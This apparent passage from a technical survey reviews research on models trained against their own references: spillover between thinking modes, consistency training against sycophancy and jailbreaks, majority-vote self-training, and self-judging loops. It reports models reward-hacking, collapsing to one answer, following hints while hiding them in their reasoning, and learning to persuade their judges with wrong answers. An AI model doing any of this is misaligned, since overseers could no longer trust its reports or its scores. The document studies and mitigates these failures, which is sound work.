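The most detailed evidence on spillover between modes comes from Zhu and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights in non-thinking mode only. Each step used 256 mathematics problems, and the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Gan and colleagues also found thinking disguised as direct answers, but their rewards gave a bonus for answering directly.

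As the largest model's direct answers became more accurate, they came to resemble its thinking. Their average length grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and the number of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" grew from 1.3 per answer to 13. Zhu and colleagues then compared the style of answers using the probabilities the original model assigned to each one in thinking mode and in non-thinking mode. By this measure, an answer from the trained model was more like thinking than a direct answer from the original model in 94% of comparisons.

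Because resemblance does not prove that the accuracy came from the thinking mode, Zhu and colleagues tested this by changing the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. They found eight directions in the 4,096-dimensional activations that capture much of the difference between the two modes. While the trained model wrote an answer, they ran the original model on the same words and copied its values along those eight directions into the trained model. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%. The original model scored 18.9% in this test, so the swap removed 75% of what training had added. The same operation removed 22% when applied to eight directions of ordinary variation and nothing when applied to eight random ones. Copying the trained model's values along the original eight directions into the untrained model gave it half of the gain.

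These percentages are rough, since each condition had only 180 answers, but another experiment supports the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues multiplied the change that training had made to the weights, by factors that went above three, and tested the resulting models. Accuracy rose to at most 72%, below the original thinking mode's 74%. In up to 51% of answers, the models also wrote the marker that closes a block of thinking, although the prompt had already closed the block. The original model never did this in 1,260 direct answers.

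The switch between the modes depends on a small part of the network. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a few of them pick up most of the information from the empty thinking block in the prompt. When Zhu and colleagues cut off access to that block for the 5% of heads that attend to it most, the original model's activations moved 78% of the way to thinking mode. One of those heads alone accounted for 44% of the shift that training had caused.

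A reward for correctness can move the switch because it favours answers that contain some reasoning, which helps with hard problems. Correct answers in a group tended to look slightly more like thinking than wrong answers to the same problem. A single gradient step on such groups shifted the activations a little towards thinking, but the shift disappeared when Zhu and colleagues shuffled the advantages among the answers in each group.

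The effect also occurs with other training methods. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, tested two Qwen3 models and one from another family, MiniCPM, after reinforcement learning, imitation of worked solutions or a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. They measured the average difference in activations between thinking and not thinking, then cancelled the movement that training had caused in that direction. This removed between 42% and 79% of the improvement in nine trained models that had improved. The same correction raised accuracy in two other models that had got worse and moved away from thinking, which suggests that the intervention does not simply damage the model. The remaining improvement is not necessarily new skill, because one direction may not capture all the leakage.

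Even before such training, the two modes are not fully separate. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered problems from the 2024 AIME in its direct mode. Its answers averaged 4,062 tokens and contained the word "wait" 646 times. Answers from an older Qwen model with no thinking mode averaged 1,729 tokens and never contained the word.

### What convergence does to a gap

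In the derivation's terms, these studies trained $B$ but not $A$. Liu and Honavar measured how far each mode of the largest model moved during reinforcement learning, as a share of the original distance between the two modes. By the end, the non-thinking mode had moved 66% of that distance and the thinking mode 10%, and the gap between them had shrunk by more than half.

A reward for how much thinking helps would count this as a loss, even though the direct answers improved. The gap had compared thinking with answering directly, but now it compared long reasoning with shorter reasoning labeled as a direct answer. A small gap could therefore mean either that thinking doesn't help on a problem or that the model is thinking in both modes.

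If a gradient can reach the reference mode, suppressing the reasoning that has leaked into it is a far easier way to widen the gap than improving the thinking mode. In the largest model that Zhu and colleagues trained, pushing direct-answer accuracy back from 43% to 17% would widen the gap by 26 points. To gain as much by improving, the thinking mode would have to go from 74% to 100% and solve every problem.

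A designer can avoid this by taking the reference from a frozen copy of the original model, whose direct answers stay at 17% however the current model changes. But the gap then no longer describes the current model. Another option is to separate the two modes in the architecture, as *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) proposes after finding that the non-thinking mode of released models behaves like "a softened form of thinking". The fewer weights the modes share, the closer $a \cdot b$ gets to zero, and the less training one mode changes the other. Separation would also remove useful spillover, where practice in one mode improves the other.

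## Training a model to agree with itself

Rewarding the gap between two modes of a model encourages anything that makes them differ. Consistency training instead trains one behaviour of a model to match another. For example, a model given a hint that 2 + 2 is 5 can be trained to answer as it would without the hint. Because the model gets no reward for outperforming its reference, the main danger shifts from sabotage to agreement on something wrong.

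Suppose a model picks a certain wrong answer 60% of the time when the user suggests it (the hinted rate) and 10% of the time otherwise (the plain rate). The two rates agree whether both end at 10% or both end at 60%. If the objective is to shrink the squared difference between them, ordinary gradient steps change both, and they meet at 35% if both move equally easily. With a stop-gradient on the plain answers, only the hinted answers are trained directly, but this training can still shift the plain rate, which serves as the reference. If the plain rate rises 0.2 points for every point the hinted rate falls, they meet at about 18%, whereas a frozen reference stays at 10%.

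### Matching outputs and matching activations

Output matching, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the text of the answer. The model first answers a clean prompt. The training program then adds a cue to the prompt, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", and trains the model to reproduce its original answer.

Activation matching, which Irpan and colleagues added, works on the model's internal state while it reads the prompt. It minimizes

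$$\big\lVert h(\text{prompt with cue}) - \text{sg}\big(h_0(\text{clean prompt})\big)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $h$ stands for the current model's activations and $h_0$ for those of the model before training. The program averages this over all layers and over the closing words that both prompts share.

Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea without any training. They gave Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion weights, a prompt that suggested a wrong answer, and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they overwrote only a single layer, it avoided the answer 65% of the time.

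The methods differ in when they compute the reference. Irpan and colleagues take the clean answers and activations from the initial weights and keep these references fixed. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also uses the original model when matching internal states. It trains only a small set of added weights, which are switched off to compute the reference. The procedure Africa and Mani describe recomputes the clean reference at every step, with a stop-gradient, which keeps the reference up to date but lets it drift through spillover.

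### When the clean answer is good

Irpan and colleagues applied both methods to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, and to jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that a model answers it. The table gives their results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | Before training | Output matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user's wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
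| Correct on MMLU without hints | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

This model was already hard to sway. The gain was larger for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. It avoided the user's wrong answer 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after output matching and 80.1% after activation matching, with no loss on MMLU. Output matching almost eliminated jailbreaks in Gemini, but the model then refused about a quarter of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding ordinary examples of such requests to the training data would fix this.

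For the jailbreak training, they kept only examples where the model refused the clean request and answered the disguised one, so the target was always a refusal. They warn that without such a filter, the same procedure can make a model consistently unsafe.

Gautam and colleagues extended consistency training to four more problems, and output matching worked on all of them. One was the prefill attack, in which someone writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", and lets the model continue. Output matching reduced the effect of these attacks on harmful requests to zero. In another test, a few harmless facts about Hitler's life led a model to answer as if it were Hitler. Training against this one persona also stopped the model from adopting 43 others. A third problem was that Gemma 3 writes replies that resemble distress when a user keeps rejecting its work. Output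 matching nearly eliminated these replies, while the methods that match internal states made them more common.

However, a target that suits one situation can be wrong in another. After training against distress, the model's jailbreak rate rose from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that it had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, when the right response to a jailbreak is to refuse. Training the same model against jailbreaks more than halved its sycophancy but left the jailbreak rate at 51%, so the training does not always have its intended effect.

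### When the model already misbehaves

Africa and Mani tested what consistency training does to models that already have a fault. They trained open models with 7 to 70 billion weights to misbehave, which gave them 108 deliberately misaligned models, and then applied seven consistency methods in 602 runs. The models had four kinds of fault:

- Reward hacking: for example, the model writes a program that simply contains the expected test results.
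- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow set of bad examples, here risky financial advice, leads to harmful behaviour in general.
- Spurious correlation: the model relies on a misleading clue, such as rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- Sycophancy: the model confirms a user's wrong arithmetic. About 20 examples in which the user was right were enough to teach this.

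Two of the seven methods are output matching and activation matching. In the other five, the model writes new answers to train on. Depending on the method, it picks its most confident answer out of three, uses a small ranking model to choose among answers produced in different ways, keeps answers that stay the same in another format, revises a draft, or attaches its own score to an answer. The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion weights.

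| Fault | Rate before | Activation matching | Output matching | Range for the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −55.2 | −48.5 | −27.7 to −1.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −17.2 | −17.5 | −5.3 to +0.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | +9.5 | −13.2 | −3.9 to +2.5 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +18.8 | +10.0 | −1.7 to +7.8 |

Activation matching reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs, which is unlikely to be chance. Output matching reduced it in 7 of 20, which could be chance, even though sycophancy rose by 10 points on average.

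The two matching methods may also have damaged the models. Models averaged 28% on MMLU after activation matching and 26% after output matching, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Models trained with the other five methods scored about 52%. A model scoring near chance would be bad at exploiting a test and at noticing that a user's arithmetic is wrong, so lost ability could explain part of both effects. These capability figures need checking, because a breakdown of the same runs by model gives much lower averages for the other five methods.

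### Does choosing the best answer explain the results?

Africa and Mani first looked for an explanation in how some of the methods choose among candidate answers. Let $\eta(s)$ be the share of answers with score $s$ that are misaligned. They prove that if $\eta$ rises with the score, choosing the highest-scoring of $k$ answers increases misalignment, and a larger $k$ never weakens the effect. If $\eta$ falls with the score, choosing the highest-scoring answer reduces misalignment.

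Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score, and 60% of these are misaligned, compared with 40% of the low-scoring half. A random answer is then misaligned 50% of the time. The highest-scoring of three random answers comes from the high-scoring half unless all three are low, which happens one time in eight, so it is misaligned 57.5% of the time. If $\eta$ were flat, choosing the highest-scoring answer would not change the misalignment rate.

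The curves were mostly close to flat. For one method and a 70-billion-parameter model, the misaligned share varied only between 47% and 56% across score groups. Choosing by score could therefore add at most nine points to the share of misaligned training answers, yet the five answer-writing methods increased reward hacking in models of this size by an average of 23 points. In a separate test on a smaller model, training on a single answer per prompt reduced reward hacking more than training on the best of sixteen for all three methods.

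As a control, Africa and Mani trained models on their single most probable answer to each prompt, without scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, emergent misalignment by 0.8 and sycophancy by 0.7. They conclude that training on the model's own answers is enough to weaken brittle faults, because those answers are distributed differently from what the model would normally write. They attribute the rise in sycophancy to scoring and selection.

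The second conclusion is weaker. Only one method raised sycophancy significantly more than the control did, and that result was not corrected for multiple comparisons. Among the five answer-writing methods, the two largest increases came from revising a draft (+7.8) and attaching a score (+6.0), neither of which involves choosing among candidates.

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is more uniform than reward hacking. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, whereas reward hacking took many forms, so pressure towards agreement would strengthen sycophancy and reduce reward hacking. This explanation may also fit the results at 70 billion parameters, where all ten runs increased reward hacking, perhaps because larger models exploit tests more uniformly, but Africa and Mani call this evidence exploratory.

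Africa and Mani also explain why their sycophancy results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues, who started with ordinary models whose clean answers were usually not sycophantic. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so their clean answers often were too, and training spread the fault. This explanation is convincing for the methods in which a model writes new training answers, because the fault can pass directly into them. It fits output and activation matching less well. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no user suggestion for the model to agree with. Damage to the models or drift in the recomputed reference could also explain the increase in sycophancy, and repeating the experiment with a frozen reference and intact MMLU scores would help separate these causes.

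### Following a hint without mentioning it

Output matching can also make a model's reasoning less informative. The target answer comes from a prompt without the hint, so it never mentions the hint. A model that imitates such answers can learn to stop mentioning hints while still following them. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls this obfuscation.

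Their alternative, rate matching, compares only how often a behaviour occurs. The model writes 128 answers to the clean prompt and 128 to the prompt with the hint. Let $p$ be the share of hinted answers that choose the suggested option, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share of clean answers that do. Each hinted answer earns

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p),$$

where $T$ is 1 if the answer chooses the suggested option and 0 if it does not. With shares of 40% and 5%, an answer that follows the hint earns −0.21 and one that does not earns +0.14. The reward ignores everything else in the answer, so it puts no direct pressure on whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

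If the program divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, the size of the difference between the two shares cancels out and only its sign matters. Without that division, the formula suggests that the push weakens as the shares converge.

Imran and colleagues trained two open models, with 8 and 20 billion weights, to resist one type of hint, an argument for a wrong answer. They then tested the models on five other types of hint, using very difficult questions. In the smaller model, rate matching and output matching reduced hint-following on the new types about equally. In the larger one, only rate matching reduced it on average. When a hint did change the answer, output matching made both models much less likely to mention it. Rate matching mostly preserved these mentions, but they became rarer in the larger model on the type of hint used in training. A reward based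 only on final answers therefore reduces the pressure on the reasoning but does not remove it.

The current model also produces the clean share, so this reference could drift. Imran and colleagues describe an optional anchor reward that keeps the share near its value before training, but they did not use this reward in their experiments. They saw little risk of drift because the suggested option was a randomly chosen wrong answer and nothing in the clean prompt pointed to it.

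### Rewarding the most common answer

A model can also serve as its own reference without a second prompt. In majority-vote training, the model writes many answers to the same question, and the most common one becomes the label, so nobody needs to know the correct answer. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Researchers call this test-time reinforcement learning when the model trains on the test questions themselves.

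Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and other answers the remaining 25%. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins the vote. If each round of training doubles the odds of the winning answer and the others shrink in proportion, the shares change as follows.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, also the average reward | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% |
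| Right answer | 35% | 25% | 16% | 9% |

This is joint drift, since the reward more than doubles while accuracy falls by three quarters. It also resembles collusion between two firms that both falsely report low productivity. Once nearly all answers contain the same mistake, a different answer gets no reward, even if it is right.

Taking more samples does not help when the model's most probable answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error: the model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may not show which answer is most probable. More samples reduce only the second. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, the right answer wins the majority vote about 32% of the time with five samples but only about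 2% of the time with 101. Wang and colleagues also point out that a wrong answer with a large majority looks as reliable as a right one, so the votes alone cannot reveal the problem.

### Why majority votes often work anyway

Training a model on its own majority answers often teaches it something new. If training on one question didn't affect its answers to others, this method could only make the model more certain of answers it already favoured. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite an earlier experiment in which it raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's majority answers on a set of mathematics problems from 66.4% to 85.2%.

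The proposed explanation is spillover between questions. Each training step combines gradients from many questions, and at practical batch sizes a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answers. Correct labels push the weights partly in a shared direction, because they reward skills that many questions require. If wrong labels push in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel. A hundred equal pushes in unrelated directions add up to only about ten times one push, compared with a hundred times if they share a direction.

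Wilson and colleagues computed the training step that majority votes would produce and the step that correct labels would produce from the same answers. In five models, the two steps pointed in the same direction once the researchers corrected for sampling noise. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined step still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct labels preserved the direction, but reversing the same share by a consistent rule, which targeted the longest correct and shortest incorrect answers, destroyed it. Training on correct labels still produced better majority answers in the end than training on majority votes.

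Whether the model's mistakes have something in common therefore matters more than how many it makes. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, is a mistake that recurs in the same form across many prompts, which may be another reason it is hard to train away by self-agreement.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) documents an extreme case of a shared mistake. During majority-vote training, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters came to answer "1" to almost every question. Giving the same answer every time guarantees agreement without solving any of them. The model's average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of questions whose correct answer was 1. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the same pattern in 2025 work by Shafayat and colleagues, where accuracy first improved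 and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its own labels.

Hard questions make this more likely, since *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that GRPO gives the weakest majorities the most weight. In a large group where a share $f$ of answers match the label, each matching answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. This advantage is 1.22 for a 40% vote and 0.33 for a 90% vote, so each matching answer has almost four times the effect when the label is less certain.

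*What If Consensus Lies?* proposes withholding positive rewards unless one answer is clearly ahead. This would stop an answer with 40% of the votes from being rewarded over one with 35%, but would still reward a mistake the model makes 95% of the time. The method in *Don't Peek at the Answer* blocks the gradient from the words of the final answer, so that the reward acts only on the reasoning before it. Accuracy then stayed close to that of training with correct labels. But the reward still comes from the model's own votes, so a wrong majority can reinforce the reasoning that leads to it.

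Self-confidence rewards replace the vote with a measure of how certain the model is, such as the average log-probability it gives to the words of its answer. They also work for free-form text, where a program can't easily tell whether two answers match. But they score a confident mistake above a hesitant correct answer. They also reward a confident style on every question, so their errors are less likely to cancel out. Wilson and colleagues found that such rewards agreed less well with correct labels than majority votes did. In Africa and Mani's experiments, training on the most confident of three answers reduced sycophancy in only 4 of 27 runs.

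## The model as its own judge

Voting only works when answers are short enough to compare. For an essay or a piece of advice, a training program can instead prompt a language model to grade the answer. When the writer and the judge are the same model, any update that changes how it writes can also change how it grades.

### Self-rewarding training

Yuan and colleagues described a training loop in which a model judges its own answers in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). Zhu, Jiang and colleagues ran the loop to find out when it fails in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026). In each round, the current model writes five answers to every question, then judges each one under a second prompt. The training program pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the weights to make the preferred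 answer more probable relative to the other, and the updated model writes and judges in the next round. Leading developers now use related designs. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 served as its own reward model during training.

The average score in such a loop depends on the weights in two ways. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model writes answer $y$, and $r(y)$ the score that it gives to $y$ as judge. By the product rule,

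$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla \pi(y) + \sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla r(y).$$

The term with $\nabla\pi$ makes high-scoring answers more probable. The term with $\nabla r$ raises the judge's scores for answers that the model already writes. DPO and most reinforcement learning methods leave out the $\nabla r$ term because they treat each score as a fixed number (in effect, a stop-gradient). The judge then changes only as a side effect of training the model to write answers.

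In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Cohere trained one model as both writer and judge, using the judge's own verdicts to train both roles. The judge checks each answer against a list of requirements, such as "exactly three bullet points", and marks each one yes or no. The model's score on IFEval, an automatically graded test of following such instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The judge had begun to approve almost everything, which Dash and colleagues call "always-yes collapse", and this left the writer nothing to learn from. When they penalized generous verdicts and added some examples with known correct verdicts, the score instead rose to 77.0% after 100 steps.

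### Ignorance, style and persuasion

A judge can overrate answers for three reasons, even if it has not become more lenient. First, the writer and the judge are the same model and share the same errors, so a model that writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will also approve that claim as a judge. Second, the model favors its own style. Dash and colleagues point out that a model may be most overconfident about the answers it produces most easily. Third, the writer learns to persuade the judge, because training moves it towards whatever the judge overrates, such as a confident claim to have checked the result.

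Of these faults, only learned persuasion can be called collusion. Ignorance and stylistic preference exist before training starts, whereas persuasion develops because training rewards it. Even so, a writer that exploits a fixed judge is more like a firm that has learned what its auditor overlooks. Full collusion requires training to also make the judge more lenient because leniency raises the reward, as happens through the $\nabla r$ term. The model's writing and judging then both move towards a laxer standard.

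A judge's ignorance and stylistic preferences can still make its scores inaccurate, because training favours any answer that scores higher than it deserves, whatever the reason. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, 40% contain errors that the judge notices, and 30% contain errors that it misses. The judge accepts 60%. If training eliminates the rejected answers and leaves the other two groups in the same proportion, every answer passes but only half are right. Accuracy has risen by 20 points, but the judge's overestimate has grown from 30 points to 50, and its verdicts no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a judge prefers familiar phrasing, that phrasing wins whenever two answers are equally good, and it becomes more common with each round of training.

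Experiments can distinguish the faults. If a judge can solve a problem unaided, its mistakes in grading that problem are not due to ignorance of the answer. A judge from another developer should not share the model's preference for its own style. The effect of persuasion should grow as training continues.

### Self-play with hidden answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, compared a judge's verdicts with correct answers that the training never used. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged each answer without an answer key. DPO then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou ran two rounds of this process and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

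The writer had to answer in a fixed format with thinking switched off, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. Zhou did this deliberately, because a judge can overrate a writer only as far as the writer makes mistakes. If a share $a$ of answers is right, and the judge accepts a share $f$ of the wrong ones and rejects a share $m$ of the right ones, its pass rate exceeds accuracy by

$$(1-a)f - am,$$

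which is never more than $1-a$.

On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key instead, the pass rate did not rise significantly and accuracy rose about 3 points. The inflated pass rate therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts.

Zhou then used the original judge to grade wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of those from before training and 89% of those from after. Zhou does not make clear whether the judge used during training received the writer's updates, but this test shows that the wrong answers became more convincing even to a judge that had not changed.

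The judge model accepted more of the wrong answers, but a lack of knowledge explains little of this, because it solved 93% of the problems correctly on its own. A preference for its own style can't fully explain it either, because other models also accepted more of the wrong answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights (also the writer) | 65% | 91% |
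| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The rise was larger for the Qwen judges than for the others, so some of the persuasion may have been specific to that family.

Zhou repeated the loop with Gemma 3 as both writer and judge, using five seeds and 256 test problems. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16, 21 and 16 points while accuracy stayed at about 24%, and the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The pass rate did not rise in the other two runs. Whether the writer learns to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts therefore depends partly on chance, and a developer who tries the method once may see no problem.

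The Gemma runs also complicate Zhou's view that the errors fool the judge by their substance and not their form. In the Qwen experiment, the wrong answers the judge accepted became shorter on average. But in the three inflated Gemma runs, the share of outputs cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%, so rambling or unfinished answers may have contributed.

### Answering before judging

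An instruction to solve the problem first and reject when uncertain did little to help the Qwen judge, which still accepted 72% of wrong answers on the smaller test set. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, even with the writer's solution in full view. Zhou calls the ordinary verdict "anchored", because the solution on display pulls the judge towards it, and the new procedure "de-anchored". (This is unrelated to an anchor in a training signal.)

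*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of why it helps for a judge to commit to its own answer before grading. Three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and a model's solution gets each number right but adds them up to 31. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution with a score of 0.82. A judge that had already committed to the correct total, 41, would have found that the answers differ.

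If the judge's answer does not depend on the writer's, the judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. It therefore cannot accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes itself, which was 7% of the time here. When instructed to solve the problem first, the judge accepted 72% of wrong answers, so its answers must have depended on the writer's.

The safest version hides the writer's solution from the judge. The judge solves the problem itself, and a program checks whether the two answers match. When Zhou used this as the training reward for the Qwen writer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three seeds and two rounds. For the Gemma writer, a separate Qwen3 model did the checking and accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers in each of three runs. One of those seeds had also shown no inflation under ordinary judging, so the very low acceptance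 rate is stronger evidence for the method than the absence of inflation.

Under favourable conditions, the fix prevented inflation but did not improve accuracy. The judge could solve 93% of problems that the writer, with thinking switched off, mostly got wrong. If thinking were switched on in both roles, the same model would often repeat its own mistakes, and checking whether its two answers match would resemble taking a majority vote between them.

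A weak judge can do worse by answering first. Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs for each problem, without any training, and compared how often they approved their choice with how often that choice passed hidden tests. Committing to its own solution first increased the overestimate from 59 points to 64 for a judge with 1.7 billion weights, but reduced it from 38 to 23 for one with 8 billion. Like voting, answering first is hard to apply to essays.

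Related work supports changing how the judge works instead of only rewording its instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on systems that rewrite their own prompts, found that revising a judge's criteria soon stopped helping, while fixing the order of its output gave the only reliable gain. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports severe reward hacking with judges that don't reason before their verdict. With judges that reason first, the writers also improved according to a stronger outside model. But that model is a judge too, and Zhou's results show that persuasive errors can transfer from one judge to another.

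### Why more judges did not help

The last row of the table shows that wrong answers often passed even when judges from three families all had to agree. Judges that respond to the same thing, how plausible an answer looks, tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each accept 90% of plausible wrong answers and 10% of implausible ones, and half of the wrong answers are plausible. Each judge accepts 50% overall. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept 25%, but in fact both accept

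$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^2 + 0.1^2) = 41\%.$$

If training makes every wrong answer plausible, both judges accept 81% of them. Adding judges lowers the acceptance rate at any level of plausibility, but the writer still gains by making wrong answers more plausible.

When Zhou trained the writer on the unanimous verdict of all three judges, the share of wrong answers they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%, which suggests the writer had learned to satisfy judges in general.

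### Calibrated judges with separate weights

Agnihotri and Kapoor had much better results with a calibrated judge, which means that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be correct. Their judge gives a probability that a solution's final answer is right. The program asks with the two options in both orders, averages the probabilities to get $p$, and computes the reward as

$$r = \sigma\big(1.036\,\text{logit}(p) - 0.556\big).$$

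Here $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\sigma$ is its inverse. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the two constants to 1,024 answers they knew to be right or wrong, then kept them fixed. With these constants, a raw probability of 0.8 becomes a reward of 0.71.

They used this reward to train a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights for 100 steps. Its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the reward came from the answer key and 72.8% when it was random. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy of the training answers.

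The judge and writer had separate weights. The judge was a frozen model with about 27 billion parameters that Agnihotri and Kapoor's company built on a newer Qwen model. Because the judge was frozen, training couldn't make its grading more generous. Agnihotri and Kapoor also acknowledge that much of the benefit may come from using a strong judge to train a weak writer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a calibrated model can safely judge itself.

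Calibration is also unlikely to be the main protection. The formula preserves the order of the scores, so if the judge scores a wrong answer above a right one for the same problem, calibration doesn't change that. In a control run, Agnihotri and Kapoor took the probabilities from the underlying Qwen model's next-word predictions and applied the same kind of correction. The average reward also stayed 9 to 13 points below true accuracy, and the writer reached 75.5%, which is not significantly worse. The judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones probably mattered more. When only one of eight answers was right, the calibrated judge ranked it first 59% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

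The average reward did exceed true accuracy in another run, which used only problems that the writer mostly failed. The reward was 0.28 and accuracy was 17%, close to the writer's accuracy in Zhou's main experiment. The judge's rewards were too high, but the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9 to 10% for all 50 steps, so there was no sign that the writer was getting better at persuading it. These results come from one run per reward.

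Other judges with separate weights did much worse. Wang trained a half-billion-parameter writer on GSM8K problems against frozen judges of different sizes. The table shows the change over 150 steps for three Qwen2.5 judges.

| Judge's weights | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

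This writer did not improve detectably with the answer key either, so the judges did not cause the lack of progress. But the fall to 9% shows that a weak judge can do harm. Freezing the judge keeps the scoring rule fixed, but the writer can still learn which wrong answers that rule scores too highly.

### Frozen and updated judges

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues compared a frozen judge with one that changes along with the model being trained. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give safe answers and used GPT-5 as the outside assessor. In one version the current model judged its own answers, and in the other its original checkpoint did. At the start, 89.9% of the answers were safe. The table shows the share of safe answers after three rounds, with the figures for reversed verdicts calculated from the changes they report.

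| Training condition | Frozen judge | Updated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| 15% of the judge's correct verdicts reversed | 89.3% | 76.6% |
| 80% of the judge's correct verdicts reversed | 54.4% | 11.6% |
| Training concentrated on questions the judge gets wrong | 87.7% | 74.5% |

In ordinary training, the version with the updated judge scored 0.7 points higher, though a difference that small could be chance. The updated judge's agreement with GPT-5 rose from 84.8% to 91.1%, while the frozen judge's stayed at 84.8%, so learning to write better answers also improved the model's judging. Training on reversed verdicts made its judging worse. The two versions were level after the first round with reversed verdicts, but the damage to the updated judge then affected later rounds.

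A smaller Llama model, with 3 billion weights, collapsed under ordinary self-rewarding training without any interference. Its share of safe answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4%, and its agreement with GPT-5 fell from 72% to 44%. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues then identified the part of each update that would change the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers, and removed half of it. The model finished with 84.4% safe answers, which suggests that damage to its judging had caused most of the collapse.

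Other studies found that training the writer and judge together did little or no harm. In *EvoLM* (2026), where the grading criteria improve along with the answers, using one model for both roles gave the same average score as using two, 69.3%. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge trained alongside the writer improved slightly on a separate test of judging, from 92.61% to 93.95%. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports roughly equal results from self-judging and an outside judge with 6 billion parameters.

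A frozen judge can still be a poor one. When Dash and colleagues used their untrained starting model as a frozen judge, the writer's IFEval score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost the same as at the start. With a stronger outside judge and the same checklists, the score reached 84.0%.

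## Standards that move with past performance

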